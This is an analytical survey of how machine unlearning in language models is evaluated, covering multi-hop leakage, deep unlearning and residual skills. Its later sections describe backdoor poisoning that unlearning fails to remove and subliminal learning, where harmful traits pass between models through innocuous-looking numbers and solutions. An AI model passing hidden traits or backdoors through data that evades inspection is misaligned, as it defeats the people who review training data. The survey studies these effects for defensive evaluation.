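Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The model no longer names his country when asked, but when asked on which continent he held citizenship, it answers "Europe". *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how its benchmark questions are written, but doesn't report any model's answer to it. The continent question is multi-hop, meaning it takes two or more facts to answer. Here the facts are that Louis Joseph was French and that France is in Europe. Only the first is in the forget set F, but the second doesn't answer the question on its own.

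A model could still get to "Europe" in at least three ways. One is that it kept the fact and used it. An unlearning method can make "France" an unlikely reply to questions about his citizenship without breaking the link between his name and France, and later layers could use that link to produce "Europe". A direct question would not reveal this residual knowledge.

The model may instead have memorised the conclusion. If a training document listed Louis Joseph among European nobles, the model could connect his name with Europe directly, without using any link to France. If that document was in F, the unlearning left some of F's content in the model, but the model may still have lost the fact about France.

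Or the model may infer the answer from what it is supposed to keep. A page in the retain set R might mention that he was born at Versailles. His name is also a clue, and there are only a few continents to guess from. The retrained reference has the same page and clues, so it would also answer "Europe", and an unlearned model that does the same is behaving correctly.

Running the question on the retrained reference therefore controls for retained facts and for guessing, as it does with probes. It can't distinguish a hidden fact from a memorised conclusion, because the reference lacks both if they came from F. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a conclusion that no training document contains. The prompt could assign an arbitrary colour to each of twenty countries, with green for France, and ask for the colour of Louis Joseph's country. No document connects him with green, so the model has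 to use the fact that his country is France.

| Source of the answer "Europe" | Reference on the continent question | Unlearned model on the colour question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | Only guesses | Better than the reference |
| Conclusion memorised from F | Only guesses | No better than the reference |
| Retained facts or clues | Also answers "Europe" | No better than the reference |

The list of countries is a hint, but both models get the same hint. A failure on the colour question would be weaker evidence than a success, since a model might use a fact only when answering familiar questions.

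### Six forms of reasoning

Most earlier multi-hop tests used chains like Louis Joseph to France to Europe. Qian and colleagues added five other forms, because an unlearning method that stops a model from reaching a fact in one way may still let the model reach it in another.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | Louis Joseph was French, and France is in Europe |
| Rule and case (modus ponens) | Every Seeker has to catch the Snitch, and Harry Potter is a Seeker |
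| Alias (Leibniz's law) | Whatever is true of Tom Riddle is true of Voldemort |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | Hedwig and Pigwidgeon are both owls |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | The minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it isn't Scrimgeour |
| Backward from a failed consequence (modus tollens) | Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic; X doesn't, so X isn't his student |

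They tested three models (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion) and six unlearning methods. The facts came from the Harry Potter books and from MQuAKE, an existing collection of linked Wikidata facts. GPT-4o wrote the questions under instructions not to reveal the forgotten fact, and other language models filtered out questions that didn't break down into the intended facts or had several right answers. The MQuAKE part has 500 questions for each form. The measure is

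relative drop in accuracy = 1 − (accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model)

Qian and colleagues also name this "forget quality", but it has nothing to do with TOFU's p-value. On Llama, the drops in per cent were:

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Modus tollens | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
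| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −43.9 | 71.0 |

The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the material to be forgotten, records how the copy's weights change, and shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction. It cut accuracy by 63.5 per cent on chained questions but by only 27.6 per cent on modus tollens questions. Qian and colleagues conclude that testing only direct and chained questions can greatly overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

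Attention shifting, which trains the model to attend less to the important words in F, lowered accuracy on the direct questions by only 5.8 per cent, so the model still states nearly all of the facts. The model's success on multi-hop questions therefore shows failed unlearning rather than hidden knowledge. The same is mostly true of RMU and of PALU, a method that evens out the model's top candidates for the first words of a sensitive answer. Both left about four fifths of the direct accuracy in place.

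For the methods that did suppress the direct answers, the chained questions give little evidence that the facts are still there. With the task vector, accuracy fell slightly more on chained questions than on direct ones, as expected if the facts were gone. NPO gives stronger evidence, because accuracy fell 71.9 per cent on direct questions but only 60.6 per cent on chained ones, though guessing could explain the gap. Suppose the original model got 100 chained questions right and NPO erased the facts behind 72 of them. If the model then guesses 11 of those 72 conclusions correctly, the drop is 61 per cent. That is about one correct guess in six, which isn't a high rate for questions about continents.

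The modus tollens gap is much larger, and guessing alone probably can't explain it, but the form of the questions might. The Harry Potter example that Qian and colleagues print asks what follows if every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and Entity X won't. Anyone can conclude that X isn't a student of Dumbledore without having heard of either. If many of the modus tollens questions are like this, they test whether the model can follow a short argument, and forgetting facts shouldn't affect accuracy on them much. PALU's results on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen fit this reading. Accuracy fell by 80.4 per cent on direct questions and rose by 0.9 per cent on modus tollens ones. This reading would also help explain how attention shifting could raise Llama's modus tollens accuracy by 43.9 per cent, since unlearning can't have added any facts.

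Three graduates checked whether the questions broke down into the intended facts, and scored a sample of 50 for each form at 98 per cent or higher. But a question can pass that check and still be answerable without the forgotten fact. Another printed example asks what Hagrid and "the giant" have in common.

A model can also fail multi-hop questions about facts it still has. After unlearning with RMU, Llama could still give most of the direct answers, but its accuracy fell by over 80 per cent on elimination, alias and shared-property questions. The unlearning probably damaged the model's handling of unusual questions about the topics it was meant to forget, since lost facts can't be the main cause of these failures.

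The published averages don't show how often a model answers a multi-hop question correctly when it can no longer state the underlying fact. They also compare each unlearned model only with the original. As with RWKU, there is no retrained reference model, so even a per-question figure would include guesses and conclusions drawn from retained facts. Qian and colleagues also tried recovery attacks, such as rounding the weights to 4 bits, and multi-hop answers usually came back at least as readily as direct ones.

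### When the direct answer goes and the multi-hop answer stays

*Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that also used MQuAKE, gives stronger evidence that a model can decline to state a fact but still answer questions that depend on it. In its motivating example, Elon Musk asks a developer to remove his personal information. The model might then decline to name Tesla's chief executive but still say where Tesla's chief executive was born.

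They made models forget 523 single facts and asked multi-hop questions that depended on one of them. "Ranking" below is the percentage of questions where the model's top prediction was correct, and "overlap" is the ROUGE-L recall of its written answers. The method is NPO with further training on R.

| Model and score | Direct, forgotten | Multi-hop, forgotten | Direct, retained | Multi-hop, retained |
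|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 ranking, before | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 ranking, after | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3.1 overlap, before | 58.1 | 29.2 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 overlap, after | 51.2 | 29.1 | 74.0 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3.5 ranking, before | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
| Phi-3.5 ranking, after | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |

Unlearning removed only about a third of the single facts from Llama, so surviving facts can explain most of the multi-hop answers it still gets right, but not all of them. If the forgotten facts are spread evenly over the multi-hop questions, at most 66.8 per cent of those questions rest on a fact that the model still ranks first. Llama ranked the right answer first on 90.0 per cent of them, so at least 23 percentage points remain unexplained. For Phi-3.5, a smaller model, the same calculation leaves 52 points unexplained.

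It is unclear how much of this is reasoning from hidden facts. Llama's ranking score on multi-hop questions was 98.1 before unlearning, yet the answers it wrote contained only 29 per cent of the right words. The ranking score therefore seems to count many answers that the model wouldn't give. Phi's multi-hop score rose after unlearning on both forgotten and retained questions, so the extra training on R must have made the right answers easier to rank first whether or not the model knew the facts. For instance, a model could learn that the answer to questions about continents is usually "Europe".

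The written answers support a weaker version of the claim. After unlearning, Llama's overlap score on direct questions was 31 per cent lower for forgotten facts than for retained ones (51.2 against 74.0). On multi-hop questions, it was 16 per cent lower (29.1 against 34.5). The two groups' scores were nearly equal before unlearning, so forgetting a fact also lowered scores on questions that depend on it, but proportionally only about half as much.

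One of the printed answers shows that a model can answer correctly without relying on the expected fact. The question asks which continent contains the country where the sport of Castres Olympique, a French rugby club, comes from. The expected reasoning identifies that country as France, but the original model identified it as the United Kingdom and still answered "Europe". If unlearning had removed the fact about France, the answer would have stayed the same and the benchmark would have recorded a leak.

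Choi and colleagues propose a fix called MUNCH. GPT-4o splits a question into single steps, the original model answers each step, and the system refuses if the unlearned model gives any of those answers a low enough probability. Adding MUNCH to Llama after NPO unlearning lowered its multi-hop ranking score from 90.0 to 7.4 for forgotten facts and from 95.4 to 86.2 for retained ones. MUNCH is a filter, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't erase anything from the weights. The developer also has to keep running the original model, which still contains all the forgotten facts.

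### Facts that other facts imply

Choi and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how many hops a model should forget. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) takes up the strictest version of the problem, in which a fact counts as forgotten only if nobody can work it out from the facts that remain in the model. In the paper's example, a model has to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still gives Xavier Ross as Camila's husband and as Wyatt's father, anyone can infer that Wyatt is Camila's child.

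Let K be the facts the model knew, G the facts that unlearning removed and k the target. Write Ω for everything that follows from a set of facts under a fixed list of rules. The model has deeply unlearned k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ G)

There are usually several ways to achieve this. In the Flores example, removing either the husband or the father along with the target is enough, so there are two minimal sets of deletions. Wu and colleagues define recall as the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using the set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. A method that removes only the target gets a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1.

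Researchers trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. To stop a model from deducing a relationship, a method must remove a minimal set of facts, which includes the relationship itself and enough others to block every deduction of it. No method removed at least 80 per cent of such a set while keeping at least 80 per cent of the other facts. Gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 came closest, removing 75 per cent of a minimal set on average when it kept at least 80 per cent of the other facts. Keeping only 80 per cent means losing roughly 140 facts to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, but blocking every deduction could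 require removing more than ten facts.

Some of the difficulty may come from the rules. As printed, two of the ten rules for "child" count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. If the experiments used the rules in this form, an unlearning method had to block some deductions that sensible readers would not make.

Wu and colleagues checked each fact with a direct question, then used a program to apply the rules to the facts that passed. They never asked a model to make the deductions, so the results show what someone could work out from the model's answers, not whether the model would make those deductions itself. As usual with direct questions, a fact that the model has merely learned to withhold also counts as removed.

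Retraining without F would not produce a high score on this test. If F contains only the sentence about Camila's child, R still contains the facts that identify her husband and Wyatt's father. A model retrained on R learns both facts and, with enough reasoning ability, will name Wyatt as her child. Deep unlearning requires deleting facts that nobody asked to remove from the training data. That can be reasonable for protecting a secret, but a method that fails the test may still have removed all the influence of F.

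The policy also has to specify how far beyond the target fact unlearning should extend. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The deduction is only probable, since meteorites form craters too, so the policy must also say whether probable conclusions count. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) nevertheless requires that nobody be able to infer the target, and criticizes TOFU and MUSE for not testing this. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues limit the scope to rephrased and reversed versions of the fact and one step of reasoning. They tested 15 methods on three datasets and found that unlearned models still answered paraphrased questions.

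### Do well-connected facts leak more?

If related facts help a model get back to a forgotten one, facts with many connections should be harder to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this on Harry Potter and on US senators from 2000 to 2010, using four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each topic they built a network of people, places and events that the source texts mention together. They then gave every prompt an entanglement score:

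score = sum over the entities in the prompt of (number of mentions × 0.85^hops)

Here "hops" is the entity's distance in the network from the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter once and someone two steps away once scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. Each mention adds at most 1, so the score is close to a count of the names in the prompt. (Shah and colleagues give one prompt a score of 71.2, which would take at least 72 mentions under this formula, so they must have computed something slightly different.)

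Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores got more factual answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After training on substitute answers, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the correlations were negative in all eight combinations of topic and model, at −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues infer that training on substitute answers leaves the route to a fact intact but hidden, while gradient ascent damages the weights that well-connected facts share.

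The change of sign is consistent, and a method that suppressed every answer equally wouldn't obviously produce it. But the correlations are small. A correlation of −0.25 means the score accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in factual recall.

To find out whether entanglement causes the difference, Shah and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to raise or lower their scores. For each topic they used 100 prompts with low scores and 100 with high ones. Factual recall changed as follows:

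| Change to the prompts | After substitute answers | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

These effects are large and in the predicted directions, but they are not good evidence because the rewriting changed the content of the prompts as well as their entanglement, as the printed examples show. One prompt says that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during a battle, and the rewritten version names the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. Another rewrite adds the names of senators who joined Ted Kennedy in voting against the Medicare act of 2003, and wrongly includes Paul Wellstone, who died in 2002. In the opposite direction, a prompt that names four senators becomes "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation."

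When a prompt contains more names and events, the model can repeat them or build on them, so its answer may contain more true statements even if it recalls nothing. The scoring makes this worse because judges rate what percentage of a response is objectively verifiable, and the published instruction includes neither the question nor a correct answer. After gradient ascent, adding names makes a prompt more like the text the model learned to avoid, which could strengthen the suppression. Removing the names lets the model write true generalities about climate legislation. The prompts' wording could therefore produce the results in both halves of the table, without any difference in what the weights still hold.

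The starting values are also odd. Recall after gradient ascent was 0.37 for the high-scoring prompts and 0.13 for the low-scoring ones, the reverse of what the negative correlations would suggest. The experiment shows that naming more entities can greatly change an unlearned model's answers, and that the direction of the change depends on the method. It is much weaker evidence about whether connected facts survive. A better version would keep the prompt fixed and vary the number of training documents that connect the fact with others, which is possible with invented facts.

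### Text derived from the forget set

Unlearning requests often cover whole texts, and what a model can derive from a novel is harder to list than a set of family relationships. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a score that shows successful unlearning on F would also show it for material related to F. They trained a Llama model on twelve fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one novel, which they call Book X. The further the fan fiction's sentences were from those of Book X in the model's internal representation, the less thoroughly the fan fiction was unlearned, as measured by a membership-inference score.

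That is weak evidence of a faulty score, because the fan fiction was in the training data and not in F. A model retrained without Book X would still have trained on the fan fiction, so the text would be familiar to it. Jia and colleagues say they have a broader goal, that unlearning a novel for copyright reasons should also affect what the model can do with fan fiction based on it. The result is a failure under that policy, but it is roughly what should happen under the retraining standard.

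Their main experiment generates a surrogate set of about 100 sentences for any F, so it doesn't depend on fan fiction. They first train a copy of the original model further on F. Then they repeatedly rephrase sentences, favouring words that are more likely under this copy, while a search moves the sentences away from F in the model's internal representation. They keep a sentence if it is fluent and far enough from F, and if the extra training raises its probability by more than it does for the bottom quarter of F's own sentences.

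They did this for three datasets (Book X, a set of toxic comments, and the biology papers from WMDP), using three models and two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU), and computed seven scores for each combination. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1 per cent), the average for the surrogate sentences differed from the average for F by more than half a standard deviation. The surrogate sentences looked less thoroughly unlearned in 68 of these cases and more thoroughly unlearned in the other nine. Differences of this size were most common for Book X, where they appeared in 38 of 42 comparisons.

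Jia and colleagues designed the sentences to expose inconsistent scores, and the differences grew when they required a greater distance from F. The 61.1 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often unlearning fails on related material. The design still suits their purpose, because one good counterexample is enough to show that a score can't guarantee that everything derived from F has been removed.

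It is less clear whether the surrogate sentences reflect anything specific to F. Training on Book X makes its plot and characters easier to predict, but it also makes fantasy prose in general easier to predict, as does training on the other eleven novels. Jia and colleagues rule out comparison with a retrained model as too expensive. It would be for the biology papers, which were probably in the models' original training data. But Book X appeared after Llama's original training data ended, and the model was trained on it only in their own fine-tuning. They could have made a reference model with one more fine-tuning run on the other novels and the fan fiction. If that model predicted the surrogate sentences as well as the unlearned model did, the sentences would be no evidence of leftover influence. Worse predictions would mean that the unlearned model kept some influence of Book X, though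 this might be the author's style rather than knowledge of the story.

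## What can training data leave behind besides facts?

An author's style isn't something a model can state or withhold. After training on Book X, a model may write fantasy in longer sentences, even in stories that share no character with the book. Yoon and colleagues set two conditions for calling such a leftover a derived capability. The skill or behaviour must plausibly be attributable to training on F, either alone or in combination with the rest of the data, and it must generalise beyond the examples in F. Their examples include skill at reasoning and habits in the use of tools. (They also include facts that return when someone rephrases the question, but those fit better under residual knowledge.)

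In the Louis Joseph example, "Europe" doesn't meet the condition about generalising, even though F never mentioned his continent. It follows from two particular facts and loses its support if either is removed. By contrast, no sentence in a set of worked solutions implies the ability to solve a new problem, and removing any one solution would hardly weaken that ability. A developer therefore can't remove the skill by working out which facts imply it.

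The attribution condition separates a derived capability from general competence. Suppose the original model solves 60 per cent of a set of new mathematics problems and the retrained reference solves 45 per cent. The reference learned that skill from R, so unlearning should preserve it, and the other 15 points come from F. An unlearned model has kept the derived capability if it still solves 60 per cent, but if it solves only 30 per cent, it has also lost skill learned from R.

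### Worked solutions from another company's model

Yoon and colleagues' example of the copied mathematical solutions is realistic, since several AI companies forbid using their models' outputs to train competitors. After unlearning, a model might refuse every question in F but still solve new problems as well as before. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method built to preserve this skill may be useful, but they don't count it as machine unlearning.

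They argue this case from the definition and report no measurements. No published experiment seems to include all the steps: training a model on the solutions, unlearning them, testing the model on new problems, and comparing it with a model never trained on them. Several studies cover some of these steps.

Worked solutions can teach a model something that answers alone can't. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares small models trained on a stronger model's full solutions with the same models trained only on the final answers. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after training on full solutions and 6.1 per cent after training on answers. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 44.2 and 10.4 per cent respectively. These gaps probably overstate what the solutions added,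 because training on bare answers teaches a model to skip its working and may leave it worse than before. The gain also depends on the model being trained. The smallest Llama model scored 8.2 per cent on MATH with full solutions and 6.5 per cent with answers only.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model unlearn math problems from NuminaMath, a collection used for training models to reason. They then tested the model on MATH and GSM8K, treating these tests as measures of usefulness, so a lower score counted as damage. Some of the loss could instead be the correct result of removing what the problems had taught, but measuring how much would require a reference model retrained without those problems.

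Other researchers want either to keep a skill or to remove all of it. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) tries to remove hazardous material from a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, while leaving its ability to reason intact. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tries to remove mathematical skill entirely, using GSM8K training problems as samples of that skill and testing the model on other GSM8K problems. Neither goal requires knowing how much of the skill came from a particular dataset.

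*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports the closest experiment. The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and trained a reference model from scratch on the English alone. They then trained the original model to reproduce the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two almost perfectly agreed. Judged by its outputs, the original model had unlearned Korean about as well as any method could manage. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the original model learned it much faster than the reference model. The same happened with models trained to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

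Another model started from random weights and also learned to match the reference. It then learned about as slowly as the reference did, so the matching can't explain the head start. Something from the earlier training on Korean must have survived in the weights. The tests used Korean text and arithmetic problems that the models hadn't trained on, so they measured skills rather than memorised examples.

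This is direct evidence that a skill can still influence a model after the skill's visible effects are gone. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of the worked solutions, though, because the models were tiny, Korean made up half of the original training text, and a whole language is much easier to separate from R than a modest improvement in mathematics. Ordinary unlearning methods also have no retrained reference model to imitate, so they might leave more behind than this experiment did.

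### Poisoned data

In data poisoning, an attacker changes a small part of the training data so that the model misbehaves on new inputs. Poisoning makes a clear test of unlearning because the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour, whether or not it memorises any text. Unlearning has therefore failed if the model no longer reproduces the poisoned examples but still misbehaves. Experimenters can also trace the misbehaviour to its source, because they planted it and can check that a model trained without the poisoned examples doesn't show it.

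Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on two small models. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 50,000 pictures in ten classes, and fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The forget set, F, contained every poisoned example, usually about 1.5 per cent of the training data. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training.

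| Attack | What the attacker does | Sign that the influence persists |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Alters images to make the whole classifier worse | Low accuracy on new images |
| Targeted | Alters images so that the classifier mislabels one chosen test image | The wrong label for that image |
| Backdoor | Flips the labels of reviews that contain the word "Disney" | Wrong verdicts on new reviews with that word |
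| Gaussian | Adds random noise to images, or to the numbers that represent words | A statistical trace of the noise in the model |

The indiscriminate attack has the most detailed results. These are accuracies on new images, in per cent, after unlearning with the full budget:

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Continued training on clean images | 87.7 | 86.7 |
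| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Continued training of the last three layers | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| Last three layers trained again from scratch | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Retrained reference | 89.2 | 89.2 |

With 1,250 poisoned images, continued training on clean images repaired 87 per cent of the damage. SCRUB, which keeps the model close to the original on R and pushes it away on F, repaired 74 per cent. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, which is inconsistent with their own figures. The methods that changed only the last three layers made the classifier worse, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the attack could alter an image, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

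The narrower behaviours were harder to remove. Continued training on clean images typically failed to undo the targeted attack, although the classifier's general accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent removed some of the targeted behaviour but lowered the classifier's accuracy by well over 10 per cent. No method removed the "Disney" backdoor from GPT-2. This evidence is limited, however, because only 58 of the test reviews contain "Disney". The targeted attack also worked on only about 30 per cent of the images chosen as targets, so the other 70 per cent can't be used to judge whether unlearning worked.

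For the Gaussian attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues calculated how closely the model's sensitivity to each image matched the noise they had added to it:

I = (g · ξ) / (ε|g|)

Here ξ is the noise, ε is its standard deviation, and g is the slope of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image. If the model never trained on the noise, I varies around zero with a standard deviation of one. Over 750 poisoned images, the average of I was 0.35 from zero before unlearning and 0.23 from zero after continued training with some randomness added to each update, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Chance alone would rarely move an average over 750 images by more than 0.07. An ordinary membership-inference test had suggested that most of the methods worked. The remaining trace is strong evidence of leftover training influence, but it isn't a derived capability, because the noise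 barely affects how the classifier performs.

It's uncertain how far these failures apply to worked solutions. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples shift a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions in which training on clean data barely moves them. They observed this in simple linear models. If this explains the failures, poisons may be unusually hard to remove. Mathematical solutions are much more like the rest of a model's training data, so a little further training on R might undo more of their effect. The study also includes neither NPO nor RMU, and its only language model had one narrow task, judging reviews.

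Unlearning has worked better against simpler poisons. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which selective synaptic dampening, a method that shrinks the weights most important to F, removed at least part of the effect of visible patterns added to images. The method failed in their own tests, and they attribute the failure to their more adversarial attacks. *MUBox* (2025), which tests unlearning on image classifiers with flipped labels and with backdoors, also reports that success varies with the attack and its settings.

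### Traits that pass through numbers

Someone who read F carefully could at least notice the wrong labels on the "Disney" reviews. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described a case in which reading the data wouldn't help. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), gives the main experiment in detail. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

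Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such shift, so the preference can be attributed to the data. It also extends well beyond number sequences, and therefore meets both conditions for a derived capability.

Worse traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They had this model solve GSM8K problems and kept only solutions that reached the right answer and that another model judged harmless, discarding 56 per cent. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave harmful replies to neutral questions about 8 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of harmless teachers. When the training data was numbers instead of solutions, the figure was almost 10 per cent.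 Training on correct mathematical solutions can therefore change how a student behaves outside mathematics, which a test on new mathematics problems wouldn't detect.

This worked reliably only when the teacher and student started from the same weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other, but other mismatched pairs mostly did not. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix of slopes that shows how the outputs on some prompts respond to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap with the teacher's own change is

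Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student at least slightly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for owls, except in the rare cases where the overlap is exactly zero. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs isn't JΔ and the guarantee no longer holds, so a developer who copies solutions from an unrelated company's model would have some protection.

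Later experiments loosen the condition on starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many 160-million-parameter Pythia models on numbers that these models had generated. When the teacher and student were the same model, the student ended up with a stronger preference than every control in 97 per cent of runs. When they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, this happened in 19 per cent of runs, and the typical increase in those runs was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when they were the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker transfer between different models. It attributes the effect to a partly model-specific direction in the teacher's internal state, which training copies into the student.

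The signal may also be less hidden than it first seemed. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with randomly drawn numbers, keeping only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. Number frequencies alone could thus carry much of the preference, though nobody reading them would recognise a preference for owls.

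Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, question how general the effect is. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with an addition of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so "artifact" seems too strong. But Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its replies when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training, and in 12.9 per cent when it didn't, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. A test for leftover influence could easily miss it by using the wrong prompt.

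Cloud and colleagues show how a dataset can influence a model, but they did not test whether that influence survives unlearning, and they leave open whether further training on harmless data would reverse it. Gradient ascent on the number sequences would roughly reverse the training that produced the student's preference for owls, so it could remove both the sequences and the preference. There is no obvious reason why refusal training that only taught the student to decline number puzzles would affect the preference.

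### Deciding how much of a skill came from F

In the poisoning and owl experiments, the researchers planted the effect themselves, an advantage that a developer with a real deletion request lacks. A model's mathematical skill, for example, comes from textbooks, websites, computer code and perhaps several sets of worked solutions. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to trace such skill one sentence at a time. They gave new problems to student models that had trained on a stronger teacher model's solutions, then calculated how probable each sentence of the students' answers was under the teacher, the student before that training, and the student after it.

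If a sentence has a typical probability per token of 0.7 under the teacher and 0.2 under the untrained student, Liu and colleagues would attribute it to the teacher. If the probability is 0.4 under both models and 0.8 under the trained student, they call the sentence "boosted", because the student already had the pattern and training made it more common. On average, more than 70 per cent of the sentences were one kind or the other. Sentences attributed to the teacher were associated with correct answers, but boosted ones sometimes appeared more often in wrong answers.

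This helps explain how such training works, but it doesn't determine what unlearning should remove. A boosted pattern also counts as training influence if the student would have used it less without F, so a developer can't justify leaving a skill in place by showing that the model already partly had it. The method may also underestimate the teacher's influence. It scores each sentence given everything the trained student has written so far, and the untrained student may assign a step high probability only because the teacher's habits shaped the earlier steps.

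Training on a teacher model's outputs may also change preferences that a tester doesn't think to check. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and finds that this training also strengthens the student's preferences for things related to the teacher's favourite, often more than for the favourite itself. If the teacher's favourite is the owl, a tester who asks only about owls could miss a larger change in the student's preference for another bird.

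Even when retraining is possible, examining the forget set F alone can't show how much skill is attributable to it, because that depends on what is in the retained data R. Suppose two collections of solutions, A and B, teach the same techniques. A model trained with either or both solves 60 per cent of new problems, while a model trained with neither solves 45 per cent. If the owner of A asks for deletion, the retrained reference still solves 60 per cent, so the unlearned model should keep all of its skill. If the owner of B then asks too, the unlearned model should lose 15 percentage points.

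## How is a derived-capability probe built and read?

A derived-capability probe gives the same new tasks to the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference. A correctly unlearned model scores about the same as the reference, so a model can fail by scoring too high or too low. Yoon and colleagues want benchmarks to include such probes whenever a developer claims to have removed training influence. They name the parts (held-out tasks, recovery tests and, for poisoned data, a direct measurement of the behaviour the poison causes) but leave the details to whoever builds the test.

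### Building the probe

The tester first writes down which skill or behaviour F could have produced. If the copied mathematical solutions cover multi-step algebra, "solving multi-step algebra problems" is a better choice than "mathematics", because most of a model's mathematical ability comes from R. The tester should choose before anyone runs the unlearning method. Jia and colleagues warn that a developer who can pick which related items to report can make failed unlearning look successful. Their own method for generating test sentences needs only F and the original model, so testers can create the sentences before the unlearned model exists, and they can build a probe the same way.

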